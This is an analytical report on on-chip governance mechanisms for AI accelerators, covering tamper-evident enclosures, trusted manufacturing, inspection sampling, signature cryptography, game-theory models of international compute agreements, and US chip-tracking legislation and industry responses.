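A typical casing has a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties. Sensors detect this, and the casing can then erase the chip's secrets or destroy the chip with a surge of stored electricity. A battery keeps the sensors working when the main power is off. Another approach derives the chip's secret key from the physical properties of the wall, so that damaging the wall destroys the key. This needs no battery, but producing the key can take seconds,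 which is too slow to stop some attacks.

AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for an Nvidia B200. A casing between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the cooler is inside too, air or liquid has to pass through the wall, and an attacker could get in through any opening. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal foam that leaves no straight path through, and using radio waves to detect changes in its shape.

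Repairs are another problem, because technicians who open a sealed device to replace a part also have an opportunity to tamper with it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. A sealed rack would be quicker to design than individually sealed chips, but it would need spare chips inside to replace those that failed, and one successful break-in would expose every chip in the rack.

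Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters more than whether an attack is possible. Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. That argument is convincing if every chip needs weeks on a rare microscope. But a state might use such a microscope on a few chips, find a weakness, and develop a simpler method for the rest. If that method took one technician one working day per chip, 400 technicians could unlock 100,000 chips in a year.

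Defeating the hardware secretly would be much harder than doing so openly. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices log when they are switched off, so that inspectors can ask why, and that tamper-resistant cameras monitor the racks. Inspectors could also check a random selection of devices for damage. With these measures, today's technology could plausibly expose large-scale cheating, but it probably could not stop a determined state that no longer cared about being detected.

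### Building a device that rivals would trust

A state with influence over the factory might be able to compromise chips without opening them. Ansari regards this as the more serious threat from governments, because one hidden change during design or manufacturing can affect an entire production run. The change might let a favored owner escape the rules, or let a hostile government shut down someone else's data centers. A country that imports its chips would fear such a shutdown most.

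Publishing the design is a good start, and Aarne and Petrie mention open-source projects such as OpenTitan that could supply parts of it. But a published design can still contain weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published American encryption standards. They think suspicious states may insist on designing the device together from scratch, with each side having to justify every choice. Joint design would help most with the enclosure, because experts have fewer ways to prove that a physical defense works.

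Even if the design is perfect, the finished chip may not match it. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect them all without destroying the chip, because the available method is to photograph each layer and then strip it off to reach the next. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so even if one passes inspection, another may not match the design.

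Some components can be less advanced, however. Chips made with older manufacturing methods have larger features and can be simple enough to inspect. An AI chip built that way would be too slow to compete, but a guarantee processor might be fast enough. If all data entering and leaving the AI chip must pass through the guarantee processor, the governments can distrust the AI chip and still rely on the device. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure makes physical changes easier to spot, and rearranging its circuits can keep a hidden flaw from working as its maker intended.

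If the governments can't agree on one processor, two rival blocs could each supply one, and the two outputs would have to match. A country outside both blocs could trust the result as long as it didn't expect them to collude. But one bad processor could still stop the device. Petrie and Aarne describe a version with three processors from different manufacturers, where only two outputs have to match. No single manufacturer could then stop the chip or bypass the rules, but any two working together could do either.

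The enclosure needs a different arrangement because it has to keep somebody out. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give the builder a strong incentive to make them secure. They don't recommend this for guarantee processors, since the bloc that made them might hide a way to restrict its rival's chips. Nested enclosures would remove the need to trust either bloc's enclosure alone, but would probably make the chip harder to cool.

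The blocs would also have to watch production. Under the oversight Aarne and Petrie propose, factory equipment might be locked to the agreed design unless an international representative authorized a change. Each major bloc could keep someone on site. Chips would go to randomly chosen testing centers in tamper-evident packaging, and customers would receive a random mixture of devices, so that an attacker who doctored one batch couldn't arrange to buy it. Harack and colleagues point out that leading chip companies would resist letting foreign inspectors watch their most advanced processes. Making the guarantee processors in a separate, older factory would expose fewer secrets.

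### Testing one chip in a thousand

Aarne and Petrie would also have inspectors test a random 1 in 1,000 finished devices, including by triggering the self-disabling mechanism and taking detailed images of the chip. Suppose an attacker has slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production. Each has a 99.9% chance of avoiding the sample. The chance that all 1,000 avoid it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the inspectors have a 63% chance of picking at least one. (A footnote in Aarne and Petrie mistakenly describes the formula for this result as the probability that none is sampled.)

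| Compromised chips | Chance that inspectors pick at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Sampling chips for testing is a good defense against secret training on doctored chips but a very poor one against stealing a model. At 40% of their rated speed, 1,000 chips as fast as an H100 would need more than two years to reach the five governments' limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 10,000 chips it would take about 87 days, but at least one of them would almost certainly be tested. Stealing a model may take only one compromised chip that handles the model's weights, and that chip has a 99.9% chance of escaping testing.

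The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognize any compromised chip they sample. Full imaging is expensive, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors might use it on only some of the sampled chips. If inspectors imaged one in ten, and the flaw showed up only in the images, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 would drop from 63% to 9.5%. Raising the overall sampling rate would be affordable by comparison. Fully imaging 3 in 1,000 devices would give a 95% chance of catching the same batch, but would destroy 0.3% of production.

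### Keys that somebody might have copied

Each chip needs a private key to sign its attestations. Someone could copy that key when the factory installs it, then use the copy to make an ordinary computer impersonate the chip. To prevent anyone from adding fake chips to the system, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring production publish its own list of the chips' public keys. Outsiders could then compare the lists to find extra or substituted keys, though this wouldn't reveal that a key had been copied.

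Harack and colleagues describe a further check in which the other side sends a random challenge every few seconds and the chip has to sign it. This would make it hard for an owner to take the chip offline and modify it. But this check too works only if nobody has copied the key, since a computer with the copy could answer the challenges while technicians took the real chip apart.

The governments' own keys are easier to protect, because each government can keep its key in a guarded building and wants it to stay secret. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, in addition to a quorum, so that a theft would unlock only part of the world's supply.

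### Cryptography fixed in silicon

An attacker who can break the signature algorithm does not need to steal the keys. A company that started designing a chip in 2027 might begin selling it between 2028 and 2031, and customers might run it for five years. The chip's signature algorithm would then have to remain secure until at least 2033, and perhaps well beyond 2036.

Even algorithms that experts have studied closely can fail sooner than that. Rainbow, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, reached the final round of NIST's competition for new standards. Ward Beullens's *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022) then showed that an attacker could recover a private key for one version of Rainbow in about a weekend on an ordinary computer. NIST had not yet chosen its standards, and it left Rainbow out. If engineers had already built that version into the off-switches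 of a million chips, the only complete remedy would have been to replace them all.

ECDSA, the widely used signature algorithm in Petrie's main design, has a more predictable weakness, since a large enough quantum computer could break it. This is a good reason to choose a quantum-resistant algorithm for a permanent circuit, and Rainbow's failure is a reason to plan for the replacement to fail too.

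If all five governments use the same algorithm, an attacker who learns to forge one signature can forge all five, so requiring more signatures would not help. The governments could reduce this risk by using different algorithms. Suppose three of the five must sign, and Brazil and India use one algorithm, China and the European Union use a second, and the United States uses a third. Breaking any one algorithm would give an attacker at most two of the three signatures needed, but the chip would need code or circuits for all three algorithms.

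Petrie applies a similar idea within the chip, using a mix of security blocks, some of which would use no cryptography. In one version, a block shares 10,000 secret bits with the approver and randomly selects 50 that the next license must contain. Over five years, about 100 licenses would reveal at most half of the secret. An attacker who had recorded them all would still have to guess around 25 of the 50 bits, which could take 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one attempt a second. The weakness of this version is that whoever programs the secrets at the factory could keep a copy.

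A flexHEG can replace an algorithm through a firmware update, but only if the code that checks updates is also replaceable. Ansari notes that when designers build cryptography into hardware, replacing it means replacing the hardware. An attacker who could already forge the old signatures might also send out a false update first, with a high version number and a new list of approvers, and the chips would then reject the genuine repair.

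### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne describe four routes, and the quickest ones give the least protection. Software on existing processors could soon produce records of what chips had done, but it would depend on confidential computing and could not stop an owner from running something else. New firmware could require licenses on some existing chips, but physical attacks might defeat it. Engineers could also retrofit a guarantee processor, probably in the network interface controller. If this were straightforward, deployment might be possible in two to four years.

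Building the mechanism into new AI chips would be the most secure but slowest route. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add it to all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, the process would finish between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030.

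Ansari warns that delay could make the approach impractical. Governments can require locks on AI chips only while few companies make the chips, and Ansari estimates that this could change by about 2032, or 2036 on a more optimistic view. Both dates are rough guesses, but they leave little spare time to get the hardware ready.

The research would be cheap compared with AI data centers. Petrie and Aarne propose an independent project costing $10 million to $100 million. They estimate two to ten person-years for an enclosure and 12 to 44 for choosing and designing a guarantee processor. Recording workloads accurately would take about 24 person-years, and automatic rule-checking at least 14. The total is roughly 52 to 92 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts or installing them in data centers.

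That budget would not buy a chip that could hold out against an openly hostile state. The plan's enclosure is tamper-evident, so it would show signs of an attack but might not stop one. Petrie and Aarne would leave a stronger enclosure to a separate project, perhaps by governments with access to classified research. Published progress is also modest. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, which measures a chip's power use and is far from a sealed processor that can block forbidden work.

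Harack and colleagues think it would be faster to put verification equipment elsewhere in the data center, such as on its network connections. They think engineers might design, build and deploy it after as little as several months of focused work, using older chips that both sides could inspect. This equipment could give governments evidence of cheating sooner than a flexHEG could, but it would not give them a lock inside the AI chip.

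### The chips already sold

None of these routes fully covers AI chips that companies have already bought. Some of these chips could receive new firmware or a replacement network controller, but an owner planning to break the rules would refuse both. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' records, followed by random inspections to check that registered owners still have their chips and have not assembled them into large secret clusters. Governments might also recall some chips to add the mechanism.

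They think gaming processors could probably be exempt. The best ones are not much weaker than data-center chips for AI work, but anyone who bought enough of them to rival a large data center would attract attention.

The unlocked chips would become less important as new chips arrived. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. If every new chip had a lock from some date onward, and nobody retired any old ones, the unlocked chips' share of that computing power would fall to 43% after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three. A state relying on old chips would gradually lose its ability to compete at the frontier.

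But the old chips could still compute as much as before, and better training methods would let them produce more capable models. A census would also have to be extremely thorough. Aarne and Petrie expect that it could reach very high coverage fairly easily because a small number of companies hold most of the chips, but governments could press those companies to falsify their records. If the world had the equivalent of 15 million H100s, a census that missed 1% of them would leave out the equivalent of 150,000. An owner who connected all the missing chips could reach 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days.

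## Whether states would join and stay

A government has less reason to attack the locks on its chips if it is better off keeping the agreement. Aarne and Petrie use a simple game-theory model to estimate when that would be true.

### A model with two rival powers

Two major powers have already agreed to limit AI development. Each can keep to the agreement or secretly break it, for example by training a forbidden model. Once the other side finds out, it abandons the limits too, and they race until one of them wins or a catastrophe ruins both.

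The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value a state places on continued cooperation, which the model sets at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If it is 1.5, the state values winning half as much again as cooperation.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to break the agreement wins, if there is no catastrophe.

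Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A state that breaks the agreement therefore has an expected payoff of U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D). The agreement is stable if this payoff is below 1 for both sides.

Aarne and Petrie's main example sets the value of winning, U(W), at 1.5 and the probability of doom, P(doom), at 0.1. Cheating then makes sense only if a state's chance of winning after it cheats, P(W|D), is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74, which is roughly three-to-one odds. If the other side detected the cheating immediately, the cheater would have no head start and about a 50% chance of winning, so cheating would be worth only 0.675, compared with 1 for cooperating.

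The table shows how the limit on the first defector's chance of winning changes with the other two inputs.

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) = 5% | P(doom) = 10% | P(doom) = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 88% | 93% | No limit |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

Every figure in the bottom row is below 50%, so these states would rather race even without a head start, and faster detection could not preserve their agreement.

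The value a state places on winning matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued resources in proportion to their quantity might put it at 2 to 10, while one content with its present position would put it near 1. Their 10% risk figure is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raised the figure because an uncoordinated race should be more dangerous than the average future, but a government's own estimate could be much lower.

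The appendix also contains an algebra mistake. If P(doom) is high enough, cooperation is stable even when the first defector is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1/U(W). But setting P(W|D) to 1 in their condition gives U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, so the threshold should be 1 − 1/U(W). When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, not 67%. The two formulas agree when U(W) is 2, and for higher values the printed threshold is too low. When U(W) is 4, it is 25% instead of 75%. The mistake does not affect the 74% limit, which comes from the original condition.

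A differently constructed model supports the correction. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that the threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a state gains 0.5 over cooperation by winning and loses 1 in a catastrophe. With that two-to-one ratio, the post's formula also gives 33%. The post's author considers a much larger ratio plausible. At nine to one, a 10% risk is enough to make restraint stable.

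Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI. If losing the race were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit in the main example would fall from 74% to 61%, because states would lose less if the gamble failed.

### When restraint depends on trust

Aarne and Petrie describe their game as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other will, but to race if the other races. Mutual cooperation and mutual racing are therefore both stable. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

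*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a trust dilemma, in which neither country gains by accelerating if it believes the other will be careful. Suppose two countries are equally likely to develop artificial general intelligence first, but either can raise its chance to 75% by accelerating while the other stays careful. If coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, the higher chance is worth 25. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected harm to each country from rushed development is less than 25, and a trust dilemma if the harm is greater. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma.

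Verification can supply some of that trust, but faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each suspect the other would never stop racing, and say the model may also apply to the United States and China. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster. When trust is intermediate, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each side loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Very fast detection again makes it worthwhile to stop first.

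Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a fixed period before deployment. Measuring how much computation a rival uses would do little to reveal progress that came from a better training method.

### Why locked chips could make cheating pay

Aarne and Petrie expect verification-only agreements to be more stable than ones in which chips enforce a common ruleset. Enforcement makes cheating harder, but if one side disables it on its own chips, its rival's chips remain restricted.

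Suppose two blocs must both sign any rule change. In March, the first bloc secretly uses a firmware flaw to remove the limits on a million of its chips. The second finds out in June. Under a verification-only agreement, it could start its own large training runs that day. Under an enforced ruleset, its chips would still block those runs, and lifting the limit would require the first bloc's signature. The first bloc could also let those chips lock down by refusing to sign the next update. The second bloc would then have to break the locks on its own chips, which would take longer if the hardware were more secure.

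In the main example, if the first bloc had a 60% chance of winning under verification, cheating would be worth 0.81 and the bloc would do better to cooperate. If the locks on its rival raised that chance to 85%, cheating would be worth about 1.15.

Two blocs cannot solve this problem by changing the number of signatures required. If either bloc could lift the limits alone, it could leave at will, and the ruleset would be no more binding than verification. If five governments required four signatures and one of them cheated, the other four could release their chips together, but any one of the four could block the release by siding with the cheat.

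Even a short delay in responding can matter. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind that agree to pause AI development for 36 months. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret program progresses faster the later it starts. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years in. The leader has to discover the secret program within that time, and faster detection costs more.

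A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating if, as Gan assumes, cooperation is worth 2.5, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. In Gan's example, both countries would pay for that much monitoring until month 18.9. If the leader needed two months to restart its own program, cooperation would stop being worthwhile after month 10.9. Gan does not model locked chips, but time spent unlocking them would count toward that restart time.

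A different weakness of verification-only agreements is that everyone keeps large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if an agreement collapsed, they could all turn to forbidden work at once. Aarne and Petrie point out that this danger might discourage cheating. In their main example, defecting is worthwhile only if the defector's chance of winning is above 74%, and raising P(doom) from 10% to 20% raises that threshold to 83%.

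Too much danger can have the opposite effect. In a version of Gan's model where racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, a betrayed leader would at first rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to retaliate is not credible, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Aarne and Petrie's model excludes this possibility by assuming that a betrayed state always races. That assumption is reasonable if losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, but much less so otherwise.

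### When a short violation would be enough

Verification is valuable only if the other side has time to respond. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that enforced rules would be better if a brief, large-scale violation could give one state a decisive advantage or do catastrophic damage. In the extreme case, where the first defector would be certain to win unless a catastrophe occurred, cheating in the main example would be worth 1.35.

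An imperfect lock could still deter such an attempt. Suppose a failed attempt was always detected and started a race with even odds, worth 0.675, while a successful one was worth the full 1.35. States would then do worse on average by cheating if the lock stopped more than about 52% of attempts. If failed attempts could go undetected, however, states could keep trying.

In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not think a decisive violation was very plausible. With nearly real-time verification, the violation might have to succeed within hours. Slower verification would leave more room for cheating. If chips reported only once a week, a state with a million H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP between reports, eight times the five governments' proposed limit.

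A decisive violation might not involve training. A state could use a model it already had for a massive cyberattack, and a lock that only limited training would not prevent the attack.

### Leaving by building new chips

A state with its own chip factories could also leave gradually by making chips without locks. How much warning the other states got would depend on both the limit and the factories.

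Suppose a state began making 20,000 unlocked chips a month, each as fast as an H100. Running at 40% of their rated speed, the first month's chips could reach the limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 43 days. If a data center was ready, the state could pass the limit within about ten weeks of starting production. Replacing a million locked chips at the same rate would take more than four years.

Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading chip supply chains across countries so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone. This would make leaving much harder, but a state that wanted its own chip industry for other reasons might refuse to join on those terms.

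Treaties usually also give members a legal way out. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest a frontier data center has been built so far is also four months, so signatories could resume development before an outsider that had started building one overtook them. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements.

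Finke assumes that signatories cannot switch off each other's chips. If a withdrawing state's chips were locked, giving notice of withdrawal would not unlock them, because the other governments would still have to sign new firmware. The treaty would need to specify which governments had to sign the firmware and what would happen if they refused. A weak right to withdraw could also undermine the agreement, since Finke expects states to be more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

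### Getting the leader to join

Aarne and Petrie treat joining as the same choice as staying, except that one state starts ahead. They suggest that even a leading state with an 80% chance of winning might join, given plausible values for the other inputs. With the values in their main example, that state would narrowly decide against joining, because racing would be worth more, at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08. If it thought the risk of catastrophe was 20% rather than 10%, racing would be worth 0.96 and it would join.

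The trailing state could offer concessions to make cooperation worth more than 1.08 to the leader. It has a strong incentive to do so, since its 20% chance of winning makes racing worth only 0.27 to it. The concessions might include better trade terms or a larger share of the permitted computing power. However, if they left the trailing state too badly off, it would have less reason to stay in the agreement.

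The country leading in AI might prefer to make promises instead of sharing control. Aarne and Petrie describe a "sovereignty guarantee", under which the leader would keep developing AI but prove that it was not building technology to defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents, or deploying powerful non-nuclear weapons that threatened those countries. It would keep most of the benefits of its lead. Its rivals would have good reason to object, because nobody can list every dangerous technology in advance. By the time a new one appeared, they might be too far behind economically and militarily to bargain. They would do better to demand a balance of power while they still had leverage.

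In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that the state that is behind can be more reluctant to pause than the leader. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while a mutual pause removes that risk and leaves the leader ahead and still likely to win. By their formulas, the leader prefers a mutual pause to racing alone if the harm from a catastrophe would be at least 0.3 times the value of a safe win. For the other state, the threshold is 2.9 times. These figures assume that the winner takes everything, technological uncertainty is low, and the leader has a 75% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

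The disagreement comes from whether each agreement preserves the leading state's advantage. Aarne and Petrie's agreement keeps a rough balance of power, which requires the leading state to give up its advantage. Roussel and colleagues' pause preserves that advantage, so the state behind is more tempted to cheat.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players. Roussel and colleagues expect additional states to make a pause harder to sustain, but do not model them. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) allows any number of participants and notes that violations are easier to observe when there are few participants, though each deal still has its own verification costs.

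Adding rivals would have mixed effects in Aarne and Petrie's model. With five equal states and no head start, each would have a 20% chance of winning, so racing would be worth only 0.27. But a state with a fifth of the world's power might value having all of it at 5 instead of 1.5, which would raise the value of racing to 0.9. The states would also have to decide whether a violation by one small member should end the agreement for everyone.

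Neither Aarne and Petrie nor Gan covers bargaining over vetoes. A government that withholds its signature to win a concession is neither cooperating nor defecting in Aarne and Petrie's sense. Gan includes a negotiation in which the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses, but leaves out later renegotiation.

Aarne and Petrie treat each state as a single decision-maker with fixed preferences. Roussel and colleagues list domestic politics among the complications they omit and cite the example of a US president's party favoring short-term policies that help it keep power. An election could also change a government's view of the danger. If a president who put P(doom) at 30% lost to one who put it at 2%, the limit on the defector's chance of winning would fall from 95% to 68%, with U(W) still at 1.5.

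Mistaken accusations may be the most serious omission for a system built around detection. If the parties checked each other every month and each round had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years would be about 45%. If any alarm started a race with even odds, honest cooperation would be worth roughly 0.85 instead of 1, and the 74% limit would fall to about 63%.

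The newer research does not fill this gap. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) analyzes when the threat of ending cooperation can deter cheating among any number of players, but assumes no false alarms. Gan also leaves out false findings. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught in a small violation could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. A falsely accused state could try to clear itself the same way, but would have to reveal more to its accusers than it agreed to when it joined.

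## How governments and chip makers have responded to on-chip controls

Researchers can use game theory to suggest when states ought to accept shared control of AI chips, but no state has yet had to decide whether to accept it. The closest evidence is how governments and companies have reacted to simpler controls that the United States would run alone. Most of these reactions concern tracking chips' locations, which is a much smaller demand than letting foreign governments switch the chips off.

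### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is meant to help the US Commerce Department find out whether exported AI chips have gone to China or other restricted destinations. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

Few dispute that chips are being smuggled. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s in under a year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

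The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a forum post by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes the bill's main provisions. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. The definition includes software, firmware and hardware, but also periodic audits at the buyer's site, so Commerce could comply without changing the chips. The most demanding option is ping-based verification, which estimates a chip's location from the timing of its replies.

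Commerce would also have a year to write a rule requiring companies to tell it when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when there was evidence of tampering. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and, if it chose to require them, up to two more years to do so. If the act became law in December 2026, they might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. Rehman points out that the original bill allowed only 180 days for the first requirement and obliged Commerce to impose the stronger mechanisms it found appropriate ("shall"), whereas the revised text only permits it to ("may").

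None of the provisions Rehman quotes would stop a chip from working. A chip that failed a location check would keep running while officials investigated, so the system fails open and relies on people to respond.

The bill is close to passing. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Politico called this a significant endorsement (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). As of 4 December,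 the final text had not come out.

The chip provision in the defense bill seems likely to become law, since Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but congressional leaders can still remove it. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act.

### Two approvers, both American

The other two bills would restrict sales. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal adds that the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block export licenses for other advanced chips. Congress would in effect be a second approver within the same government, but a sale would go ahead if it did nothing. An earlier proposal, the No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act, would have required approval from both Congress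 and the executive branch for some exports, so inaction by Congress would presumably have blocked the sale.

American lawmakers are evidently comfortable with dividing control over chips among American keyholders, but their reasons for supporting tracking make them unlikely to include China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in November that a consensus was growing for limits on chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Scott went further at the December hearing, saying of the route by which chips reach China, "That door must be locked. The key must be thrown away."

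A vote for the Chip Security Act is weak evidence of support for joint control. A senator could support tracking because it helps keep chips from a country that a flexHEG agreement would have to include as a partner.

### What chip makers say they can build

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, publicly opposed the act, arguing that Congress was moving too fast. Its chief executive objected to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushed security features could undermine global trust in American chips (SIA, 2026).

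Nvidia is a member of the association, but its engineers seem to have been less worried in private. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act and a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had reacted to the tracking measures with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America reported on the interview in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment, so the quotation depends on the memory of Foster, who wants the bill to pass.

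The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already run on H100s. The group also complains of a catch-22 in which trade associations want proof that tracking works at global scale before anyone may require it at that scale.

Nvidia has since gone beyond prototypes. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. The software was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require it for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. The requirement makes it harder for Nvidia to keep arguing that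 similar measures are infeasible, though software that a cooperative customer installs could still fail against a smuggler.

Independent researchers are more positive than the trade association and more cautious than the campaigners. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares methods by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and favors a central ping-based system backed by physical inspections. CSET's researchers expect the cost to be manageable but not trivial. The system would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they think its significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

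*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that early demonstrations could locate a chip to within a few hundred miles. That is too imprecise to distinguish Singapore from southern Malaysia. Members of the institute's working group still considered such signals useful for deciding which chips to investigate first.

The same error would matter far more if location determined whether a chip got its next license. Suppose the system wrongly flagged 1% of a million honestly owned chips. Inspectors using the flags as leads would have 10,000 chips to look into, many of them probably in the same few buildings. But if a failed check automatically stopped renewal, those chips would shut down even though their owners had done nothing wrong. Evidence that tracking is good enough for export enforcement therefore isn't enough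 to show that it is good enough for operating licenses.

CSET also recommends that a trusted third party, certified by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This would reassure American regulators who don't want Nvidia to check its own compliance. It would do little to reassure China, since the US government would choose the third party. In a shared system, several governments could each run their own servers and compare the results, but each would then learn where everyone's chips were.

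### Tracking is one thing, a kill switch another

Nvidia has been much firmer in opposing remote shutdown. In August 2025, its chief security officer argued in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that Nvidia's chips do not contain remote controls and should not, because hackers and hostile states would find a way to use them. The company has kept this position while developing its tracking software. According to Tang and Tran, it emphasizes that the location tool is not a remote kill switch and does not allow Nvidia to disable a chip.

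Requiring several signatures partly answers Nvidia's argument, since an attacker could not issue a stop order with one stolen key. But attackers could still block license renewals, and a flaw in the circuit or firmware common to all the chips could expose every one of them.

The post also mentioned the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government proposed in 1993. The government wanted to be able to decrypt Clipper users' calls, and tried to ease fears of abuse by splitting each device's key between two federal agencies, so that neither could listen in alone. This reassured few people, because both agencies belonged to the government that wanted access, and foreign customers had no reason to trust either. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could get around the access feature, and the project soon collapsed.

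Clipper is one of the few cases in which the public has reacted to a shared key built into a commercial chip, and it reacted badly. A flexHEG would differ in an important way, because its keyholders would be rivals with good reason to watch each other. It might still meet the same resistance from customers who object to anyone having access.

In 2025, Foster told Reuters that he wanted chips without a proper export license to be unable to boot up. The provisions of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes do not require this, but Foster now plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. Nvidia's private assurance was about tracking, and nothing Foster has reported suggests that the company would also accept a licensing requirement. Foster has not proposed that other governments sign the licenses.

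### What Beijing objects to

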